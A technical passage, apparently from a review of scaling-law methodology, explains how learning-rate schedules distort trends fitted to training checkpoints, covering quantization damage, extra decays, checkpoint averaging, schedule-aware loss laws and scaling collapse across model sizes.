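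They attributed the disagreement to several differences, mainly the fixed learning-rate schedule. Losses from the middle of a 130-billion-token cosine schedule are higher than the final losses of shorter runs whose schedules match their length, so using them makes short training look less effective than it is. They argued that this eventually contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

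The schedule explanation is plausible and became widely accepted, although Hoffmann and colleagues had shown only that a mismatched decay raises the loss, not that it changes the best model size. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on the best model size directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs. Starting from a close reproduction of the original setup, they changed one thing at a time and refitted the exponent each time.

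Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.88 before they corrected for batch size and 0.73 after. The imitation came close to 0.88. The table shows how the exponent then changed for models trained on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, and what each fit implies for a model with Chinchilla's compute budget.

| Setup | Exponent $a$ | Best model size at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
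| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Constant rate after warm-up, with optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The largest single change came from an accounting error by Kaplan and colleagues, who left out the compute used by the model's last layer. That layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible token. The omitted compute is only about 10% of the total for the largest models in the experiment but about 90% for the smallest, so leaving it out changes the trend's slope. Tuning the learning rate, the batch size and another optimizer setting for each model size was also important.

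Matching the decay lowered the exponent by only 0.03, both here and on a second text collection, where it fell from 0.603 to 0.574. The last row is the strongest evidence against the decay explanation, because those models were trained without decay and still gave almost exactly the same result as Hoffmann and colleagues.

Decay mattered so little because nearly all the mid-run losses were too high by a similar amount, which doesn't change which candidate is best. In the Kaplan setup, the best runs at these budgets never went beyond 10 billion tokens. At that point in a 131-billion-token cosine schedule, the learning rate has fallen by less than 1.5%, so the models were all effectively training at a constant learning rate.

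Warm-up is also part of the schedule, and shortening it lowered the exponent by 0.10. The original 3,000-step warm-up covered 1.57 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total at low budgets. Those models had to process extra text to finish the warm-up. This made small budgets appear to need a lot of data, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues acknowledge that Hoffmann and colleagues' remarks about the schedule could cover warm-up as well, though Hoffmann and colleagues gave evidence only about decay. On that broader reading, the schedule explains a good part of the discrepancy, but through warm-up rather than decay.

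This result applies only to the best model size. In the same experiments, decay lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit grew with compute. With decay, the loss also seemed to fall faster as compute increased. A researcher who used constant-rate models to predict the loss of the best finished model could therefore be wrong, even if the same models correctly predicted its size. The experiments were smaller than those of Hoffmann and colleagues, so each factor's exact contribution may differ at larger scale.

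Some evidence suggests that the finding doesn't extend to every kind of neural network. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which studied networks that approximate calculations in particle physics, found that a constant learning rate gave significantly worse scaling than a cosine schedule, and noted the contrast with language models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the simple explanation despite the correction, attributing Kaplan and colleagues' result to extrapolation from early, non-converged training. But researchers have become more careful about combining schedules. When *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reused the public data from Porian and colleagues, it kept 238 data points from one type of schedule and dropped the others "to avoid mixing schedules in one fit".

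### A power law for damage from low-precision storage

A clearer example of a misleading trend comes from research on quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight. Rounding the weights to 4 bits afterwards shrinks a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, but it also makes the model's predictions somewhat worse. The damage is the increase in loss,

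$$\Delta = L_{\text{quantized}} - L_{\text{16-bit}}.$$

This is a useful comparison for research on behavior because the damage, like flattery or bias, can get worse while the loss improves.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied how the damage from quantization depends on model size and training data. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, rounded them to 2, 3 and 4 bits, and measured the damage on 1,000 web texts. The checkpoints covered 1 billion to 206 billion training tokens. The researchers stopped at step 98,000 of 143,000 because Pythia's later training probably repeats text the models had already seen. This was a sensible precaution against one confounder, but it left them with no final checkpoints.

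The damage grew with training and was greater in small models. Fitting tokens alone gave $\Delta \propto D^{0.53}$, and a joint fit with $P$ bits per weight gave

$$\Delta = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}.$$

Ouyang and colleagues then projected this law to 100 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times as many as their most trained checkpoints were trained on. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the formula predicts that quantization raises the loss by about 0.04 at 206 billion tokens and 1.1 at 100 trillion. The larger increase cuts the typical probability of the correct next token to a third. They concluded that quantization to very few bits might not be desirable for future models, which they expected to train on that much text.

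The researchers' checks were reasonable. They found nearly the same pattern with two other quantization methods and with a different test text, and they fitted the same form to released Llama and Qwen models. But changing the quantization method or the test text can't show whether Pythia's learning-rate schedule caused the pattern, because the checkpoints stay the same.

To see how much of such a trend a schedule could produce, suppose that the damage is inversely proportional to the learning rate and doesn't depend on tokens. This assumption is arbitrary, but it gives a curve to compare with the fitted one. The two columns on the right show damage relative to the damage at 10 billion tokens.

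| Pythia tokens | Learning rate, share of peak | Damage if only the learning rate matters | Damage under the fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | almost 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 billion | 94% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 100 billion | 78% | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 150 billion | 55% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 206 billion | 30% | 3.3 | 5.0 |

The falling learning rate alone could more than triple the damage over this range. A researcher who plotted the damage against tokens would find a strong rise, but extending it to 100 trillion tokens would make no sense because the rise comes from each checkpoint's position in its schedule. However, the learning rate changes too little before 50 billion tokens to explain much of an early rise. Ouyang and colleagues found negligible damage in the 12-billion-parameter model at 3 bits until about 100 billion tokens, which fits the learning-rate column fairly well. The damage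 appeared much earlier in the smaller models, so their early rise needs another explanation.

Their explanation was that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones. They reasoned that a model that has just been through large changes should tolerate rounding, while in a late checkpoint rounding moves weights outside the narrow range of their recent values. But the learning rate sets the size of the updates, so a falling rate would itself make the weights change less. The smaller changes in late checkpoints are therefore just as compatible with a schedule effect as with an effect of more data.

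### What happens when the learning rate stays constant

A schedule with a long constant phase can separate the two explanations, because the token count keeps rising while the learning rate doesn't change. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured quantization damage in hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families. SmolLM3 was the most informative, because it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. At 4 bits, its damage rose quickly at the start, then stayed nearly flat for the rest of the constant phase. If damage grew as $D^{0.53}$, it should have become 3.4 times larger between 1 and 10 trillion tokens. When the learning rate began to fall, the damage jumped far above any earlier level.

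SmolLM3's learning rate decays only at the end of training, so that model alone can't rule out that heavily trained models may become fragile in a way that only shows after a decay. To test this, the researchers also trained a 160-million-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens and started extra decays at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion. The damage was similar after every decay. If it depended on the token count, later decays should have produced more damage, and the fitted power law predicts 2.8 times as much after the decay at 82 billion tokens as after the one at 12 billion.

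This is strong evidence that the projection to 100 trillion tokens was unsound. Pythia's learning rate fell as the models trained on more text, so a fit to their checkpoints can't separate the two effects. When the learning rate stays fixed, more text has a much smaller effect than the fit implies.

Data may still matter, and the learning rate may not be the whole cause. In the 160-million-parameter model, the damage rose slightly while the learning rate was constant. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the experiment with cosine schedules of different lengths, the damage varied with the length of training, although the peak learning rate and the shape of the schedule had a larger effect.

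Higher peak learning rates consistently led to less damage from rounding. For example, models with peaks of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses at full precision, but rounding damaged the one with the higher peak less. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which was trained for 250 billion tokens at one of four learning rates, then for another 50 billion as the rate decayed. A model's fragility therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on whether its learning rate has fallen.

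Pythia's smaller models had higher peak learning rates, which should have made them less fragile if higher rates have that effect in Pythia too. They were more fragile, so differences in peak rate probably don't explain the effect of size that Ouyang and colleagues found. All six sizes had also completed the same fraction of their schedule at any given step. The paper's conclusion about size is therefore better supported than its conclusion about tokens, even though both come from the same checkpoints.

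Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues say that the learning rate "may not directly cause this degradation". In one comparison, a cosine run ended with less degradation than a run with a constant phase, even though the cosine run's learning rate fell lower. They suspected that the growth of gradients towards the end of training might be responsible, but an optimizer that reduced this growth left the degradation almost unchanged.

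Their preferred explanation involves the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their current values. If rounding adds small, independent errors with variance $\delta^2$ to the weights, the expected increase in loss is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature in all directions. Real rounding errors are neither so small nor so independent, but the formula shows why curvature should matter. In the 160-million model, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly in each decay, much like the damage. A falling learning rate may let the weights settle into a narrower valley of the loss, where the same rounding does more harm. They present this as a hypothesis.

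Lower loss alone can't explain why rounding does more damage as the learning rate decays. Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints from the constant phase also reduces noise, and it lowered the loss, though not as much as a decay did. When rounded to 3 bits, the averaged model did better than all the decayed ones.

### Completed runs can also mislead

Using only finished models removes the mid-schedule gap, but it doesn't necessarily remove the schedule's influence, as another study of quantization shows. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. Each run completed its own cosine schedule before they rounded the weights. They found that damage grows as $D^{0.51}$.

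This exponent is very close to the 0.53 from Pythia's unfinished models, but the agreement is weaker evidence of a real effect than it would normally be. Both datasets come from models trained with cosine schedules, in which more training tokens come with a different history of learning rates. Ouyang and colleagues' checkpoints with more tokens had lower learning rates, while Kumar and colleagues' models with more tokens had gone through a longer decay.

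If the cosine schedule falls to zero after a warm-up over the first 10% of the run, the learning rate is below a tenth of its peak for the last 18%. That is about 0.3 billion tokens in the shortest runs and nearly 5 billion in the longest. If a model becomes more fragile the longer it trains at a low rate, longer runs will produce more fragile models even when every run ends at the same rate. Nobody seems to have tested whether this difference in low-rate training is responsible for the trend.

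Kumar and colleagues checked whether the cosine shape mattered by repeating the experiment on their 30-million-parameter model with a linear decay. The damage still increased with training. But a linear decay is also longer in longer runs, so this check couldn't rule out an effect of the decay's length.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated the analysis with models of 70 and 160 million parameters, using both a cosine schedule and one with a constant phase. With the cosine schedule, the damage again grew with the number of tokens. With the other schedule, it grew more slowly in the 70-million model and did not grow in the 160-million model, while the loss at full precision could be just as low or lower. The remaining growth in the smaller model suggests that more data may still increase the damage, perhaps mainly in small models with many tokens per parameter, but it is hard to generalize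 from two sizes.

Even a comparison of finished models can mislead if the schedule changes along with the variable of interest. Researchers can't hold the whole schedule fixed while changing the number of tokens, so they have to choose what to keep the same, such as the peak rate, the length of the decay or the fraction of the run that the decay covers. A trend that looks similar under several of these choices is less likely to be an artifact of one schedule. Researchers can test this by running extra decays from saved checkpoints.

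### When the training data change too

Another complication in real runs is that developers tend to save their best text for the decay. OLMo 2's learning rate falls slowly along a cosine during the main pretraining, then drops steeply throughout the short mid-training stage on selected text. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization damage rose gradually in the long stage and sharply in the short one. The steeper decay could explain the sharp rise, but so could the new text, and these checkpoints alone are not enough to separate the two effects. Their own 160-million-parameter runs used the same text collection throughout, so they are better evidence about decay.

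In the later stages of SmolLM3's training, damage fell when the model trained on long documents, increased greatly during a stage meant to teach reasoning, and fell again as the model learned to act as an assistant. These stages used different data, and some also had different training objectives, so a smooth curve of damage against total tokens would be hard to interpret even with a perfect correction for the learning rate.

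The same problem could easily arise with a social behavior. Suppose a bias score is steady for 4 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training and drops in the last 50 billion. The text selected for that last stage may contain fewer stereotypes, the falling learning rate may have made the model's answers more consistent, or the drop may have required both. To separate these effects, a researcher could start two runs from the same checkpoint, one on the old text with a decay and one on the new text without a decay. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) argues that developers should plan the two jointly. That may well produce better models, but published checkpoints will then rarely show the effect of either one alone.

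## Correcting for the schedule with extra decays and whole-curve laws

Researchers can correct for the schedule either by turning mid-run checkpoints into something closer to finished models, or by leaving the checkpoints as they are and fitting a law that includes the learning rate. The first approach usually takes extra compute, but it works for any score, including how often a model flatters users. The second can use existing checkpoints, but most of the evidence for it concerns loss.

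### Extra decays from one run

Suppose a run keeps its learning rate constant for a long phase and saves many checkpoints along the way. Developers can start a branch from any of these checkpoints. A branch is a copy of the run in which the learning rate falls to zero over a fairly short stretch, while the main run, or trunk, continues at the constant rate. Each branch produces a finished model trained on a different number of tokens.

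*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) compared this schedule with the usual cosine. For a model with 210 million parameters, a constant rate with a decay over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine runs at several training lengths. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay of only 10,000 steps almost matched the cosine. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had an average benchmark score of 46.2 with the short decay and 46.3 with a cosine.

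Branching saves compute because the finished models share most of their training. Suppose a researcher wants to train one model size to 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate runs take 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 = 70 units of training. A single run to 25, plus three extra branches that decay over the last 10% of their length, takes 25 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 29.5 units. Hägele and colleagues estimated that the whole Chinchilla suite would have needed $2.36 \times 10^{23}$ operations this way instead of $5.59 \times 10^{23}$.

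In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) trained an open Japanese model with 8.6 billion parameters and split three branches off the main run, or trunk. Each branch decayed the learning rate over 100,000 steps, or 210 billion tokens, and the branches ended near 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. The trunk and branches used about 6.7 trillion tokens in total, whereas three separate runs would have used 12.6 trillion. Benchmark scores rose quickly once each decay began, so the trunk's checkpoints would have underestimated what a finished model could do.

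These decays all had the same number of steps, so they made up 10% of the training for the first finished model but only about 3% for the third. Hägele and colleagues kept the fraction constant. In trial runs for LLM-jp-4, performance kept improving with longer decays, so the later branches might have gained more from a longer decay. The trend across the three branches may therefore slightly understate the benefit of more text. Repeating one or two branches with a different decay length would test this.

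Branches from one trunk are not independent runs. The first two LLM-jp-4 branches share their starting weights and about 1.9 trillion tokens of training, 90% of the first model's total. If that trunk happens to produce a model that flatters users unusually often, all its branches will probably do the same. Three branches can show how a finished model's score changes with more training in this run, but they still count as one run in a trend across model sizes. Starting several decays from the same checkpoint with different text orders would show how much variation the decay itself adds, but not how much trunks differ.

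A correction measured for one score may be wrong for another. During its last decay, LLM-jp-4 improved especially on school math and a set of reasoning problems. Hägele and colleagues saw scores jump at the start of the decay on some benchmarks but not on others. They also found that ending the cosine schedule at a learning rate of zero, instead of a tenth of the peak, improved the loss but reduced the average benchmark score from 46.3 to 45.9, though that difference is small enough to be noise. Flattery may not follow loss during a decay either, so it is safer to measure it directly where possible.

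Running extra decays requires the training code and suitable text, and it helps to have the optimizer's saved internal state. Extra decays work best when they branch from a stretch of training at a constant learning rate, as in SmolLM3. In a cosine run like Pythia's, the learning rate has already fallen by a different amount at each checkpoint, so the branches would differ in more than their number of training tokens.

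### Averaging the weights

Another method is to average the weights of several neighboring checkpoints, which takes no further training. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the average score of $k$ checkpoints still includes the extra loss from the weight's fluctuations. But if the fluctuations are independent, their average has $1/k$ of the variance, so a model with the averaged weight has only $1/k$ of the extra loss.

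*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested checkpoint averaging on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Averaged checkpoints from a long run performed much like a run with a shorter schedule. But averaging alone did worse than decay on every task except a medical imaging one, where the results varied a lot between runs.

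Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging greatly improved constant-rate checkpoints of language models but didn't lower their loss as far as a real decay did. Averaging did better with a cosine schedule, where the losses of the averaged mid-run models mostly matched the best losses of shorter cosine runs. That is encouraging for suites like Pythia, which use a cosine schedule.

However, public checkpoints may be too far apart for averaging. In tests by Ajroldi and colleagues, the best window was about 1% of training. That is 1,430 steps in Pythia, enough for two checkpoints, and about 14,000 steps in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, or 14 checkpoints. Hägele and colleagues got their best results with windows of at most 256 million tokens, but successive Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. It is unclear whether the best window for a large model depends on the fraction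 of training, the number of steps or the number of tokens.

An averaged model would not be equivalent to a decayed one even if their losses matched exactly. In the quantization experiments described earlier, rounding the weights degraded averaged models less than decayed ones, and the two methods could also affect flattery differently.

### Laws that include the learning rate

The scaling laws in earlier sections treat a checkpoint as if it were a finished model. Newer laws predict the loss at every step from all the learning rates up to that point. The simplest is the annealing law of Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*. For one model size, the loss at step $s$ is

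$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2 .$$

$S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, $\sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i$. It measures roughly how far training has moved the weights, and it replaces the number of tokens in the ordinary law. $S_2$ measures how much the learning rate has fallen:

$$S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}.$$

Each cut in the learning rate adds to $S_2$ at every later step, by an amount that is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the effect of a cut builds up over a few thousand steps and then levels off. Tissue and colleagues introduced this delay because the loss took between 100 and 1,100 steps to follow when they changed the direction of the learning rate. The remaining constants, $L_0$, $A$, $\alpha$ and $C$, come from fitting.

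They fitted the law to two runs of a 594-million-parameter model. Both lasted 20,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0002, one at a constant rate and one with a cosine down to zero. The result was

$$L = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2 .$$

This formula then predicted the loss of five runs of 50,000 or 60,000 steps with other schedules or lengths. The average errors were between 0.15% and 0.32%.

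The table applies the formula to four models after 40,000 steps, or about 160 billion tokens. Two are mid-schedule checkpoints and two are finished.

| Model after 40,000 steps | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at a constant rate | 8.0 | 0 | 2.765 |
| Constant rate, then a linear decay over the last 8,000 steps | 7.2 | 0.175 | 2.701 |
| Checkpoint halfway through an 80,000-step cosine | 6.5 | 0.096 | 2.741 |
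| Finished 40,000-step cosine | 4.0 | 0.199 | 2.746 |

The constant-rate checkpoint's loss is 0.064 higher than that of the model with a decay. The decay lowers $S_1$ slightly, which raises the loss by 0.008, but the $S_2$ term lowers the loss by 0.072. To correct the checkpoint, a researcher would subtract 0.064 from its measured loss.

More surprisingly, the mid-run cosine checkpoint does slightly better than the finished cosine run. The learning rates in the finished run add up to only 4.0, so the model has learned less. This is probably because the peak rate was low, since Hägele and colleagues used a peak four times as high for a somewhat larger model. The order reverses with longer training, where the law predicts a loss at 100,000 steps of 2.667 for a finished cosine run and 2.680 for a checkpoint halfway through a 200,000-step run. The size and even the sign of the correction therefore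 depend on the peak rate and the length of training, so subtracting a fixed amount from every checkpoint's loss won't work.

A version of the law for several model sizes adds a size term and multiplies $C S_2$ by $N^{\gamma}$. The fitted $\gamma$ was 0.052, so the reduction in loss from the same decay grows by about 13% for every tenfold increase in size. Comparing models of different sizes before decay would slightly understate the benefit of size. This estimate comes from models with 85 to 904 million parameters, so it may not hold for much larger ones.

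Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give a more detailed account of the decay. Their law is

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1(t)+S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^{t}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,G\!\left(\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k(t)\right),$$

$$G(x) = 1-(Cx+1)^{-\beta}.$$

Here $t$ counts steps after the warm-up, $S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates during the warm-up, and $S_k(t)$ is the sum from step $k$ to step $t$. Each cut in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by $B$ times the size of the cut. $G$ is the fraction of that reduction reached so far, which starts at 0 and approaches 1 as training continues.

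They derived this form from the simplest decay, a single drop from one constant learning rate to another. They compared the loss after the drop with the loss of a run that stayed at the higher rate, matching the runs at points where their learning rates had summed to the same total. The annealing law predicts that the benefit still to come from the drop shrinks exponentially. In the experiments it shrank more slowly, as a power law.

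The added detail makes predictions somewhat more accurate. For models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, the average error on new schedules was between 0.12% and 0.19%, compared with 0.14% to 0.25% for the annealing law. The largest errors were 0.7% and 1.0%, respectively. In another test, Luo and colleagues used two runs of 24,000 steps to predict the final loss of a 128,000-step run. The error was less than a third as large as that of a Chinchilla-style law fitted to six finished runs, which took about five times as much compute. Predictions were less accurate for very long runs and high peak rates.

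Both groups fitted their laws to runs with different schedules, which matters because the two effects can't be separated using a single cosine run. The multi-power law fits the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model very well, but that model was trained with only one schedule, so the close fit doesn't show that the law's estimate of the decay's effect is correct.

In principle, a researcher could fit such a law to flattery, with a decay coefficient that might be positive, negative or zero. The runs would again need different schedules, and the power law in $S_1$ would suit only a score that moves steadily in one direction. For most behaviors, a few branches would be easier to interpret.

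### Why loss curves of different sizes can coincide

Another approach measures the shape of the loss curve in small models and applies it to a large one, without modeling the effect of the schedule. This works if models of different sizes have loss curves of the same shape. Physicists call this match a scaling collapse, because the curves fall on top of one another after rescaling.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found it in small transformers, with 10 to 80 million parameters, that learned to predict chess moves or the pixels of small images. For a run planned for $D$ tokens, they measured progress by the completed fraction $x$, and rescaled the loss to

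$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xD)-E}{L(D)-E},$$

where $E$ is the constant term of the Chinchilla law. Every curve then ends at 1. The models had very different losses, but their rescaled curves were almost identical.

The same law explains why this can happen. Suppose the developers choose $D$ for each size so that, at the end of training, the token term $B/D^{\beta}$ is always $r$ times the size term $A/N^{\alpha}$. At fraction $x$, the token term is larger by a factor of $x^{-\beta}$, so

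$$\ell(x) = \frac{A/N^{\alpha}\,(1+r\,x^{-\beta})}{A/N^{\alpha}\,(1+r)} = \frac{1+r\,x^{-\beta}}{1+r}.$$

The model size $N$ cancels out. This simple version applies to a constant learning rate. A decay changes the shape of the curve, but it changes all the curves in nearly the same way if every model follows the same schedule as a fraction of its run.

When the learning rate decayed, the curves for different sizes differed less than the curves for different seeds of one size. This is possible because the rescaling divides each curve by its own final loss, which cancels any deviation that lasts until the end of the run. If $\psi(x)$ is the relative amount by which a run is above the average for its size at point $x$, with $x=1$ at the end of the run, the rescaled curve is off by only about $\psi(x)-\psi(1)$.

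This is direct evidence that the checkpoints of one run share their deviations. The rescaled curve shows very precisely how a run will develop relative to its final loss, but the final loss still contains the run's own deviation. The trend across model sizes can therefore be less certain than the close match between the rescaled curves suggests.

The match also breaks easily. When Qiu and colleagues gave the larger chess models somewhat more text than the best allocation, their curves no longer matched the smaller models' curves. In other networks, using the same learning rate for every width broke the match even among small models whose final losses were nearly identical.

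Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended the result to practical language models. They identified three things that have to be the same at every size: the shape of the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter, and the timescale of the optimizer. The last of these needs some explanation. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly in each step and so makes the effect of old updates fade. As a fraction of the whole run, an update's effect lasts for about

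$$\tau = \frac{b}{\eta\,\lambda\,D},$$

where $b$ is the number of tokens per step, $\eta$ is the peak learning rate and $\lambda$ is now the strength of weight decay. With a small $\tau$, a model improves quickly at first but keeps more noise in its weights.

Meta's Llama 2 models differ in both tokens per parameter and $\tau$, and their rescaled curves clearly disagree. Bergsma and colleagues trained their own suite, Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters and matched settings. The curves nearly coincided at 20 and 80 tokens per parameter. At 234, the larger models' curves for loss on the training text drifted away late in training. Their loss on held-out text stayed close to the projection, so it is safer to test for a collapse on held-out text.

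The shared curve can also be used to check a run in progress. The loss of one 1.8-billion-parameter model did not visibly rise until after 90% of training, but a comparison with a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem began at about 60%. The cause was a numerical error in the training software. Such a comparison could also reveal a faulty run that would otherwise distort the slope of a fitted trend.

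### A universal scaling law

A collapse gives the shape of the loss curve but not its height. *Universal scaling law*, the paper by Bu and colleagues, combines it with an ordinary scaling law for final losses:

$$L(x) = (1-\Phi(x))\,L_{\text{off}} + \Phi(x)\left(L_* + k\,C^{-c}\right).$$

$C$ is the compute for the whole run, about $6ND$ operations, and the expression in the last bracket is the final loss. $\Phi(x)$ is the shared curve, which ends at 1. The constant $L_{\text{off}}$ has the same role as $E$ in the earlier rescaling, but its value is chosen to make the curves agree as closely as possible. They also start measuring $x$ a few hundred steps into the run, to leave out the irregular beginning. In the forecast of a 7-billion-parameter run described earlier, the average error was 0.16% with both adjustments and 1.06% with neither.

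At a fixed fraction of training, $\Phi(x)$ is a constant, so the formula becomes a scaling law in $C$. The exponent $c$ is the same at every fraction, and only the coefficient of $C^{-c}$ and the loss at unlimited compute change. The fitted $c$ was 0.091, so ten times the compute lowers the part of the loss that depends on compute by 19%, whether the models are 30% or 100% of the way through their runs.

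This suggests comparing checkpoints of different models in a suitable suite at the same fraction of their training. The models have then completed the same part of the schedule, so the high learning rate affects them similarly. If the trend at 50% differs greatly from the trend at 100%, either the curves don't collapse or one of the runs is unusual. But the two trends come from the same runs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

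Bu and colleagues fit the scaling coefficients to all their checkpoints at once, thousands in total. A derivation in their appendix shows that, once the shared curve is fixed, this gives exactly the same result as a two-step procedure. The first step uses all of a run's checkpoints to estimate one final loss for that run, and the second fits $L_* + kC^{-c}$ to those estimates. This is another form of the "one summary per run" method, so the trend across sizes still has only as many data points as there are runs.

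They also applied the law to benchmark scores, using a different shared curve for each one. Perplexity and accuracy don't follow a power law directly, so they first transformed them. For perplexity they used the logarithm. For accuracy $a$ with a floor of $a_0$ (typically the score from guessing), they used

$$\log\frac{a-a_0}{1-a}.$$

After this transformation, the curves of different sizes largely agreed on HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Other tests covered science questions, reading comprehension and physical common sense. The pattern also held, with a few exceptions, for models that process both text and images. The results for these scores mainly show that the curves agree and that the formula fits, which is weaker evidence than the forecasts of loss for larger models.

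The largest test used the DataDecide models, with ten sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained on each of 25 text collections. Measuring each model's perplexity on 11 kinds of text gave 2,750 curves. For one collection, Dolma 1.7, the average error on each kind of text was between 0.3% and 1.3%, but the largest errors were between 3.5% and 6.9%. A single checkpoint can therefore be far from the curve even when the average error is small.

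Behavior-score curves for different model sizes could also collapse onto one curve, even if the scores rise and then fall, because $\Phi(x)$ can have any shape. But the scores would need to rise and fall at the same fractions of training for all sizes. The rescaling also divides by the difference between the final score and the offset. If a bias score rises and then returns close to its offset, that difference is almost zero, and small fluctuations would look enormous. A behavior that appears only in the larger models doesn't fit this form.

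### Which suites meet the conditions

Bu and colleagues call for the same three matched settings that Bergsma and colleagues identified. They also recommend models of at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or at least 1 billion at 100. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a collapse, because their derivation also assumes that the balance between progress and noise is similar at every model size. They say the curves need not agree if it isn't.

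Pythia is far from meeting the condition on tokens per parameter, since its ratio falls from about 21,000 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. The table shows how this affects the curves. It compares the reducible loss, $L-E$, after 10% of training with its final value, using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted and ignoring the learning-rate schedule.

| Suite | 14 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
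|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 300 billion tokens for every size | 13% above final | 56% above final |
| Hypothetical suite with 20 tokens per parameter | 49% above final | 58% above final |

After a tenth of its run, the smallest Pythia model has almost finished improving, while the largest still has a lot of improvement left, so no common curve can describe both. The models in the hypothetical suite come much closer to sharing a curve. The match isn't exact because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ slightly in this fit, so a fixed ratio doesn't keep the two terms exactly in proportion.

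Pythia's optimizer settings don't match either. The larger models have lower peak learning rates, so with equal weight decay, $\tau$ would be about eight times longer at 12 billion parameters than at 70 million.

Choosing different checkpoints can't fix this. A researcher could compare the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model with the 1-billion-parameter one after 25 billion tokens, since both then have 25 tokens per parameter. But the smaller model's learning rate is still at 99% of its peak at that checkpoint, while the larger model's has fallen to 10% by the end of training. Comparing them at the same step matches the schedule but not the tokens per parameter. No pair of checkpoints from Pythia models of different sizes matches both.

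The OLMo models have a similar problem. OLMo 2 goes from about 4,000 tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters to about 190 at 32 billion, and Olmo 3 goes from about 850 to 170. Bergsma and colleagues note that this ratio often falls with size in public model families. Developers have good reason to train small models for longer, since small models cost less to run, but the changing ratio makes their checkpoints less suitable for this kind of fit.

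DataDecide is the best public match, with 100 tokens per parameter at every size. Its largest models have only 1 billion parameters, the recommended minimum, which limits the social behaviors they can show. For a suite like Pythia or OLMo, it is safer to fit each size separately, or to use only finished models for the trend across sizes.

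## Whether longer training changes behavior in the way that greater size does

Correcting for the schedule makes a run's checkpoints comparable with finished models, but using them in a trend across model sizes also assumes that more training changes a small model's behavior in the same way that more parameters would. The usual argument for this is that both lower the loss, and that the loss determines the behavior.

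### Behavior as a function of loss

Written out, the assumption is that a score $y$ depends on model size and training tokens only through the loss,

$$y = g\big(L(N,D)\big).$$

If a behavior's score depends only on loss, through a curve $g$, then two models with the same loss have the same score, whether they reached that loss through greater size or longer training. The curve can have any shape, including one that rises and then falls, and it can differ between behaviors.

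Combined with the additive scaling law, this gives the slopes of the score against size and against tokens:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial \log N} = -g'(L)\,\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial \log D} = -g'(L)\,\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The unknown $g'(L)$ appears in both, so it cancels out of their ratio:

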